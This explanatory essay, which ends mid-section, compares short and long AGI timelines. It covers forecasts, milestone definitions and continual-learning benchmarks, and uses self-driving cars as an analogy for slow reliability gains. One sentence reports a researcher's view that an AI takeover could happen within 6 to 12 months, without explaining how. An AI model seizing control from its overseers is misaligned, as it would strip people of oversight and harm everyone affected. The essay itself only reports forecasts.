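# Short AGI timelines of about three years versus a decade or more: which roadblocks could delay transformative AI, and by how much

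## What do forecasts of three years and of ten years refer to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as human experts. No agreed test for it exists, and forecasters differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline. It is usually a spread of probabilities over dates, though in conversation people shorten it to one number, such as "three years" or "2050". People with short timelines tend to think that the abilities AI still lacks will be easy to add, while people with long timelines expect roadblocks. A roadblock is anything that would make a milestone arrive later than the current rate of progress implies, such as unreliable behaviour, a need for new basic research, a shortage of chips, a political decision to slow down, or slow adoption by employers.

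In an online exchange in December 2024, two participants disagreed about how much obstacles would delay transformative AGI. One called it "wildly optimistic" to hope that it was still more than a decade away. This participant said there might be dramatic roadblocks they had not foreseen, but that most of these would only push the date past three years. The other pointed to self-driving cars, which looked nearly finished after the robot-car races of 2005 and 2007 but still served only a few cities in 2024.

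They may also have meant different things by "AGI". In a related discussion around that time, a defender of short timelines explained that the term meant a system able to learn anything new. Such a system might take up to three more years to do substantial work, and longer to cover most remote jobs. The sceptic had already said that a gap of several years at that point would bring their views closer together.

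"Three years" also needs a starting date. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) gave a median of three years on 22 December 2024. In February 2026 Nikola added a note that moved the median to the end of 2029, because the predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and progress had affected the world less than expected. Counted from December 2024, three years end in December 2027, so the original forecast has not yet failed or come true, and a decade ends in 2034. Counted from today (December 2026), three years end in December 2029 and a decade in 2036.

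### The systems behind the forecasts

Nearly all current forecasts start from large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Engineers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct continuation becomes slightly more probable. The network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning because these help it predict text.

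Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a computer checks the answer, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is right, so developers can train on a huge scale without human graders. Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so the model does not get better at a job by doing it. The missing ability is called continual learning, and it comes up in almost every argument for long timelines.

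A model on its own answers and stops. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop where it chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a file, sees the result and chooses again until the task is done. The software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and stores notes is called the scaffold, and it can substantially affect performance. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a controlled study in which researchers changed only the tools, context and feedback around a Chinese model, GLM-5.1. Its success rate on 100 software-repair tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%.

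One of the two measures that recur in the forecasts is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it, not by how long the model takes. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take an engineer about five hours, so its 50% time horizon was about five hours. Its horizon is shorter at a stricter success rate, such as 80%. The next version, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. Because these are software tasks, a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do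 a day and a half of a lawyer's or a manager's work.

Effective compute measures what goes into a model:

effective compute = computing power used in training × efficiency of the algorithms

If a company trains on three times as much computing power, and better algorithms get the same result from half the computation, effective compute has grown sixfold. Forecasters like this measure because it combines progress in chips and algorithms. They can estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires and when companies will reach that level. A shortage of either chips or new algorithmic ideas slows the growth of effective compute.

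### The milestones

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, avoids the word AGI for its main predictions and uses a series of narrower milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could pass that point while its engineers still had plenty to do, and the definition does not cover other professions.

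*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the leading human experts at almost every cognitive task, which makes it the closest of the group's milestones to AGI in the ordinary sense. Superintelligence is a further step, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

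Moving one step along this series of milestones added about a year to the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group. In August 2026, his median was November 2027 for the Automated Coder and the end of 2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

Surveys show far larger gaps. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals responded in autumn 2023; Katja Grace and colleagues published the final version in October 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), the survey's median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

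The 69-year gap between these dates more likely comes from how the questions were phrased than from full automation also requiring economic deployment, which is Sarma and colleagues' explanation. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, for occupations as well as tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every occupation, so the two answers should be close. Respondents probably had no settled date in mind, so their answers depended on the phrasing. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, so a ten-year difference between two surveys may come only from framing.

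The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a tighter definition. The panel is a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the panel's eighth round, AGI is a commercially available system that passes two tests:

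- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this criterion demanding, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the date. The date could also fall some time after a company has built such a system, because the question was when more than half of the panel's members would agree that one exists.

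Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by its effect. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has found a clear test for that. In a discussion of the essay *Broad timelines*, a critic asked how anyone would tell people who are "permanently unemployable" from people who are unemployed. A respondent agreed that the milestones were vague and might be reached at different times, but knew of no precise ones that would serve the same purpose, which was to know how much time remains for useful work.

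LEAP's experts seem to think AI could transform society before AGI arrives. The institute also asked them to rate AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average they gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, for a combined 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's. Their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. The gap between 35% and 20% deserves little weight, because averages and medians are not directly comparable, but it suggests that many of these experts think AI could remake society while still failing LEAP's test in some occupations.

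Some predictions are barely defined. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out a precise version of this prediction before giving it a probability of about 6%. That estimate predates the evidence of autumn 2026 and would probably be different now.

### Medians and most likely years

The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. The most likely year is the single year with the highest probability. The two coincide in a symmetrical forecast, but AI forecasts are rarely symmetrical, because progress might continue at today's pace and reach the milestone soon, or it might stall, possibly for decades. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave one reason for this long tail. It expects growth in computing power and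 the research workforce to slow over time, which spreads the remaining probability over many later years.

Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder shows how lopsided a forecast can be, with a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The 40 percentage points before the median fall within 31 months, while the 40 after it take more than 40 years. On average, a month in the first period is almost sixteen times as likely as a month in the second, so the most likely year is almost certainly before 2030. Lifland could truthfully summarize this forecast, and a journalist could headline it, as "most likely in the next couple of years", "even odds by 2030" or "a one in ten chance that it takes until after 2070".

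This also makes the two camps harder to separate. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians differ by a little over two years, but their 90% dates differ by forty. They largely agree on what happens if nothing delays progress, and the roadblocks account for much of their remaining disagreement.

### Forecasts as of December 2026

| Who | When made | Milestone | Forecast | Assumes full speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
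| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 | Yes |
| Halstead, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 | Yes |
| Lifland, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 | Yes |
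| All authors of Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | Yes |
| LEAP experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI by LEAP's two tests, as judged by most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | No |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 | Not stated |
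| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | High-level machine intelligence; full automation of labor | Medians of 2047 and 2116 | No |

The rows deserve very different amounts of trust, and the forecast from the State of AI Report seems to deserve little. The report is an annual review by Nathan Benaich and the firm Air Street Capital, and its latest edition is dated 8 October 2026. The forecast reads only "AGI 2027." It will be hard to grade because it doesn't define AGI. According to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded since 2018 came true outright, and only 2 of the latest 10. Benaich also invests in AI companies, and the AGI prediction is not among the three discussed in the launch essay.

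The survey of researchers has the most respondents but the oldest answers. Researchers responded before developers had got much out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and before agents could do hours of software work. Their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, already 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, so it probably doesn't reflect what AI researchers believe now.

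LEAP is the best evidence of what a broad group of informed people thought in 2026, but its experts' median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is midway between the 50% date (2050) and the 75% date (2065). The overall median is therefore roughly 2057, though medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

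The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. When the round opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests that the panel gave too little probability to early dates, although an error about software tasks is weak evidence about other occupations.

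The AI Futures forecasts are the most detailed and also the most changeable. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028, from late 2029 a few months earlier. The November revision followed a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Other people have changed their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. It also has a section on the many sceptics. Superintelligence and takeover are two more milestones, so neither date is directly comparable with LEAP's.

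The conditions in the table's last column matter as much as the milestones. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave dates on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. LEAP's experts forecast the world as they expect it to be, including any laws, pauses and wars they think likely. The researchers' survey asked people to assume only that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects governments to delay AI by two years can therefore reasonably add two years to the AI Futures dates, but adding them to LEAP's 2050 would probably count the same delay twice.

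## Why might the abilities that AI still lacks be easy to add?

In an online discussion at the end of 2024, Seth Herd argued in more detail than most that engineers can add the missing abilities with known methods. Herd had spent about 23 years studying complex human thought with neural network models of the brain before he moved to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that agree with human ones. He expected "real AGI", a system that pursues goals and teaches itself new things, within five years.

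### Herd's argument

According to Herd, models by late 2024 had excellent language skills and a huge store of facts. They also had a good working memory, because a model can use everything in its context window, the stretch of text it takes in at one time. He thought they already beat humans at almost any short task that people can put into words. But they did only what they were told, remembered almost nothing of particular past events, managed their own thinking badly, failed at long tasks and never learned from experience. Herd thought these gaps were smaller than they looked, though the list might suggest long timelines.

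Herd called the gap between a good question-answerer and an effective agent "almost completely illusory". To make a model agentic, he proposed a prompt loop, like the one in every scaffold, that repeatedly tells the model to act as an agent working towards a goal.

Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as which repair an engineer tried yesterday and why it failed. Developers usually add it through retrieval, in which software saves records of events, searches them when something similar comes up, and pastes the most relevant ones into the model's context. Herd knew people who built chatbots this way and found it useful, although searches slowed as the number of records grew. He had ideas for something better but would not publish them for fear of speeding up AI development, so readers cannot check that part of his argument.

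Self-management, which psychologists call executive function, means deciding what to think about next, noticing dead ends and changing strategy. Herd thought models were intelligent enough for this and lacked only practice. Developers can give them practice by having a model write out its reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before it answers, and rewarding the chains that reach correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, seemed to him to have learned such skills already.

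Herd expected long tasks and continual learning to follow from the other abilities. People usually master a long task by asking someone how to do it, remembering the advice, checking their work and fixing mistakes, rather than by attempting it thousands of times. An agent that did the same would not need near-perfect reliability at every step. If it gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, it completes them all correctly in only 37% of attempts, but this rises to about 90% if it also catches and repairs nine errors in ten. For continual learning, the agent would judge for itself what was worth keeping. It could then save a note or turn the lesson into a habit by fine-tuning, which means training the weights a little further on new examples.

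This is also why he expected the additions to strengthen one another. Memory gives an agent a record of its own thinking, self-management lets it use that record to choose a better strategy, and a better strategy produces experience more worth remembering. He had developed the idea in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a 2023 post written when AutoGPT, an early prompt-loop program, was new. The post compared agents to cognitive architectures, computer models of the mind with separate modules for memory, perception and action around a central part that picks the next step. A language model could be the central part. He wrote that "we should not expect long delays", because early versions of all the modules existed and looked easy to extend, and individuals or small firms could work on them without training a large model.

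In the 2023 post, he warned that some things would fail "for deep reasons" and agreed that nobody could easily say how long the work would take. In the 2024 discussion, he also accepted a sceptic's point that a system with more interacting parts is harder to train and improve.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought models had far more ability than they could show, because developers used them in crippling ways, such as making them answer a hard maths problem without any working. He called removing these limits "unhobbling", and said developers still had to give models time to think, let them use a computer, and tell them about the organisation they were working for, since a model was like a clever employee five minutes into a new job. He thought this could produce a "drop-in remote worker"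 by about 2027.

Herd disliked the word "unhobbling" and saw the work as adding cognitive tools that let a model use its intelligence in new ways. If something is holding back an ability that a model already has, removing it should bring a large and immediate gain. But tools take time to design and test, and the model has to learn to use them well. Herd's description seems closer to what has happened since, and it gives less reason to expect fast progress than Aschenbrenner's does.

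### What has happened since December 2024

The prompt loop was as easy to build as Herd said, but it didn't produce an effective agent on its own. In 2023, AutoGPT could search the web, plan a few steps and write buggy code, but it sometimes got stuck on one of its own subgoals. Useful coding agents appeared about two years later, when developers put similar loops around much better models. By June 2025, according to Dwarkesh Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), a user could give Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a vague description and have a working application ten minutes later.

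The tasks AI can complete have grown much larger since then. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives several examples. In one, AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. In another, AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine, confirmed them and drafted fixes.

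People still choose the goals, at least in research. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes results from November 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. This is weak evidence that AI can't choose goals itself, because people may want to decide which problems it works on.

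AI models have found using an ordinary computer harder than coding. In 2025 two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Such an agent could do someone's taxes, including finding receipts in old emails, chasing missing invoices and submitting the form. Patel gave even odds that an agent could do this for a small business by 2028. Models had few recordings of computer use to learn from, and each practice attempt could take hours. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) counts computer use among the major advances of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. Bauschard writes about education and published this the day after the launch, so it is weak evidence on whether anyone has built an agent that can do taxes.

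AI models have become much better at long software tasks, with the 50% time horizon growing about sixfold in the half-year after August 2025. Herd correctly predicted that this progress would be fast, but he was probably wrong to expect much of it to come from episodic memory. Much of the gain seems to have come instead from practice in reinforcement learning environments. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build these environments, where models rehearse skills such as navigating a website or building a financial model in Excel.

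AI models learn more slowly from practice as tasks get longer. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, points out that a model which learns only whether it passed or failed gets roughly one bit of information per attempt, so a month-long project teaches it about one bit. A human engineer on the same project learns something useful from nearly every subtask, and occasionally enough to rethink the whole plan.

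Self-management also improved quickly but is still uneven. Reasoning models that followed o1 break problems down and abandon unproductive lines of thought. But when OpenAI let GPT-5 decide which questions to think hard about, many users reported that it often chose wrongly. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that weak judgement and poor self-checking still held models back. He said people take each new model for AGI, then find after a month or so that it "starts to feel dumb".

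Episodic memory exists in products too, and ChatGPT had a form of it by August 2025. Whether such memory makes a model better at its work is a harder question, which researchers have mostly studied as part of continual learning.

### Why learning on the job matters

At the press briefing for GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that AGI would arrive when AIs had continual learning.

Patel's June 2025 essay is the best-known argument that this gap matters. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking clips to post and writing essays with him. These are short tasks made entirely of language, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the models five out of ten, which he found impressive, but complained that they stayed at five. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what he and the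 audience liked. He had no way to give a model that kind of experience and could only rewrite its instructions.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. When the first makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes. He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even with plenty of extra training data on office work.

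Six months later he added an example from a dinner with a biologist, who had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many such small tasks, which change from day to day. A person can learn each task from a few words of explanation, while building a training pipeline for each one would not be worthwhile.

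Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that learning on the job was very useful, but thought something else was the main limit on most valuable tasks. He argued that coding agents in mid-2025 failed because they were bad agents or got confused, and that a better memory of the company would not have prevented those failures. Progress since then supports him on software, because agents went from tasks that take hours to much larger projects while their weights stayed fixed during use. It doesn't settle the question for the macrophage job, or for any work that depends heavily on one employer's habits.

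Patel has also cited AI companies' spending as evidence. In December 2025 he asked why they were spending so much to train models to use Excel and browse the web if models would soon learn on the job. If models won't, he argued, AGI is not close. He accepted that teaching common tools once is cheaper than having every copy learn them separately, but said this did not cover the skills specific to each company. The argument is probably weaker than it looks, because a company that gave continual learning an even chance of arriving within two years would probably still pay for this training so that it had products to sell in the meantime.

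### How a model could learn on the job

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that researchers published in October, has a compact way to describe the options. An agent has weights, θ, and a store of saved material outside them, *s*, which might include notes, records and reusable procedures. After an experience *e*, some update rule *U* changes one or both:

(θ, s) after = U(θ, s, e)

Most current agents change only *s*. The easiest way to do this is to keep the whole history in the context window, since models can pick up a pattern from examples there without any change to their weights. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, for example, a model's suggestions for the next one became good, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Longer contexts would preserve more of it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that they might provide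 much of the benefit of continual learning. But they are expensive to run, so Claude Code periodically replaces the history with a summary. Patel found that it would then undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Written notes require fewer resources, since the agent saves what seems important to a file and reads the file next time. Patel's own podcast provides a small example. Picking clips was one of his original examples of what models could not learn, and in June 2025 he still hired a person for this sort of work. In September 2026, a sponsor's message on his site described how his team used a product called Grok Bot as a producer. It matched his comments to moments in a recording, suggested edits using a file of notes on his preferences, and sent him the clips it selected. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality,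 and Patel still has editors, but the message does describe notes being used for a task he had thought models could not learn.

A retrieval system can hold far more than a notes file. Many of these systems convert each record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then fetch the records that most closely match the current situation. This fails when the useful record doesn't resemble the current situation on the surface, or when the system never saved it.

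Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared these methods in June. In one of their tests, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon reviews. The researchers disguised the column names and stored some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so an agent that learns the database's quirks should keep improving. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong. They ran each system both with its history and without, to separate learning from general ability:

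gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained about that much, at 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often kept wrong beliefs from early in the test even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Even a perfect learner would probably score below 100%, because it would have to explore first. Still, the notepad result fits poorly with Herd's view that added abilities strengthen one another, since the same model learned less with a memory tool than from a plain transcript. Herd had suggested long context as a first step,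 and it seems to be the best one so far.

The alternative is to change the weights by fine-tuning, which can store skills that nobody could write down, as the saxophone example seems to require. Its main drawback is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers demonstrated in 1989. If a company fine-tunes a model on a month of accounting work, the algorithm adjusts each weight to reduce errors on the accounting examples. The same weights also store the model's French and chemistry, and those skills can decay because the procedure doesn't measure errors on them.

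Researchers have several partial remedies, many of them from 2016 and 2017. They can mix old examples in with the new ones, or freeze the original weights and train a small add-on for each job. They can also add a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

total error = error on the new task + λ × Σ (importance of each weight × its change²)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A high value protects old skills but leaves less freedom to learn new ones, so someone has to choose the balance.

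Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm from his research group. The published algorithm mainly addresses a related failure, in which a network that trains for a long time gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. It counters this by resetting a few little-used units at a time. Sutton has co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, and its work may properly test these ideas at larger scale.

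Even if forgetting were solved, developers would still have to work out how to combine what many copies of a model learn. Patel expects such pooling to be AI's great advantage over human workers, because one model could in effect learn every job at once. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives two reasons for doubt. An accountant's copy and a therapist's copy may have changed in incompatible ways, and each will have learned its clients' confidential information.

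A model might also organise its own training. For example, if a user complained about its video editing, it would write practice problems with checkable answers and train on them until it improved. Reinforcement learning already works on almost any narrow skill for which developers build a good environment, so a model that could build its own environments might learn new skills without the developers' help. Patel thought this "just sounds really hard", and doubted that it would work for every kind of feedback.

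Greenblatt replied that the model might not need to build anything so elaborate. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles a reinforcement learning update. AI is worse than people at judging its own results in a way that stays reliable when it is trained on those judgments, and it learns less from each example. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars have logged millions of hours. Greenblatt thinks both shortcomings are matters of degree and are already shrinking.

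### How well current systems do, and when that might change

*Continual Learning Exam* is the broader of the two 2026 benchmarks. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 jobs, from finance to healthcare. Each task has five levels. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels draw on what it should have learned in earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. Giving agents feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems.

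These figures look worse than they are, because an agent that fails the first level also loses the other four. An agent that passed three-quarters of the levels it reached, without learning anything, would pass about 45% of all levels and finish about 23% of tasks, almost exactly the reported result. The headline score therefore mostly reflects how difficult the work is, although later levels may be harder, and a steady pass rate could then hide some learning. A second attempt helps even without feedback, so the 5.3 points don't cleanly measure learning either.

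The results from both benchmarks show that learning through notes and transcripts is still poor. They don't show how well weight updates would work, because every system tested kept its weights fixed. Researchers are at least measuring the problem now. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a November study of whether research agents learn from one task to the next, lists five other continual-learning benchmarks, three of them from 2026.

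Most estimates of when AI will learn as people do are a year or more old:

| Who | When | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, replying to Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast | June 2025 | Flexible learning on the job | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast | June 2025 | Learning any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | 50% by 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | October 2025 | Agents that work like an employee or intern | About a decade |
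| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Late 2025 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | Probably 2026 |
| Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | First versions in 2026, then another 5 to 10 years |

Karpathy's ten-year estimate covers more than learning. In *AGI is still a decade away*, a note on the interview, Willison explains that Karpathy was responding to talk of 2025 as "the year of agents" and meant an agent that a manager could hire in place of a person. Karpathy also told Patel that the remaining problems were "tractable", so he expects them to take ten years because they are difficult, not because of a known barrier.

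Kokotajlo and Patel disagreed more about the speed of research than about the technology. Kokotajlo expected AI to be speeding up AI research by 2028, so an invention otherwise due in 2032 would come years earlier. He imagined that a company would start clumsily, fine-tuning its model on recent work every week and eventually every day, before researchers found a more elegant method.

Douglas's prediction has less than a month left, and the tests published in 2026 don't show a solution that most people would call satisfying. A company could have one that it hasn't released, but Patel argues that competition pushes companies to release even broken early versions, so a company seems unlikely to keep a solution secret for long. In September 2026, Patel asked a panel of researchers what technical failure could leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology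 officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might never generalise well beyond their training and that continual learning might stay unsolved, though he thought this unlikely.

### Does "no obvious obstacle" justify a short forecast?

Herd's inference has held up well for abilities whose results a computer can check. Reasoning and coding improved within months of his December 2024 argument, much faster than most sceptics expected. His inference has held up less well for memory and continual learning, which he also described as fairly easy. This is probably because a program can test whether code runs, but only Patel can judge whether an edit suits his taste, and he can't judge a million edits.

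The absence of a known obstacle is informative only if people have looked for one, and by now they have. Someone at the end of 2024 might have thought continual learning was equally likely to be easy or hard, with "easy" meaning a 70% chance of a solution within two years and "hard" meaning 10%. Two years without a solution should lower their probability of "easy" from 50% to 25%. These numbers are only illustrative, and partial progress would make the drop smaller, but the lack of an obvious obstacle is now weaker evidence that continual learning is easy than it was in 2024.

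Lists of missing abilities also tend to grow. In the 2024 discussion, a critic of benchmark-based forecasts argued that companies improve what they can measure, while abilities they can't measure lag behind, often without a name. People notice these gaps only when they try to hand over a real job. Patel predicts that by 2030 companies will have made real progress on continual learning, the gap he stresses most, and that he will be pointing to other things AI still needs. The new benchmarks may help companies close such gaps by making part of a vague complaint measurable. *Continual Learning Exam* even suggests training models on its tasks, which would probably speed up progress but make later scores harder to trust.

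A missing ability delays a milestone only if the milestone requires it and nothing else can substitute for it. Greenblatt expects companies to compensate for slow learning by building huge numbers of practice environments and teaching one model what many customers need. This approach already works well in software, so the lack of human-like learning will probably delay the Automated Coder little or not at all. It is more likely to delay AGI, because many occupations depend on knowledge that exists only inside one workplace.

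The delay is also shorter than the time until a solution, because other work continues meanwhile. If everything else AGI needs were ready by 2029, human-level learning would cause no delay if it arrived in 2028, a three-year delay if it arrived in 2032, which is Patel's date, and a seven-year delay if it arrived in 2036, the end of his longer range. Patel has since moved his date for superintelligence to 2030, which makes a delay of zero to three years look more likely than one of seven.

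## How long does it take to make a working prototype reliable?

Kaj Sotala, who had started the discussion in which Herd made his case, agreed that engineers could probably improve AI's episodic memory fairly easily, but doubted that it would soon be good enough for real work. He argued that going from a prototype to something robust can easily take years or decades, especially in fields where success is harder to define and test than in games, mathematics and programming.

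His first example was chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers presented in 2022. OpenAI's o1, which used this simple idea systematically, came out about two years later. His second example was self-driving cars, which did well in the 2005 and 2007 competitions held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seventeen years later, in 2024, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, still served only a few cities.

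Self-driving cars had therefore already taken about eight times as long as chain of thought. A three-year forecast for AGI can accommodate a two-year lag but not a 17-year one, so Sotala's range is too wide to be much use until we know why driving took so much longer.

### Self-driving cars from 1986 to 2026

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel about an even older demonstration, a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Around 2014, a friend who worked there took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close.

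Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small part of the Austin market in 2024. The first public service came 13 years after the 2007 competition and about six years after Karpathy's perfect ride.

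The service then grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The article suggested that Waymo could reach a million by early 2026 if this growth continued. Growth was slower than that, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* put the figure at a little over half a million in November 2026.

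Waymo's crash record is good. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own calculation, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures for human drivers leave out freeways. IIHS studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers overall. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

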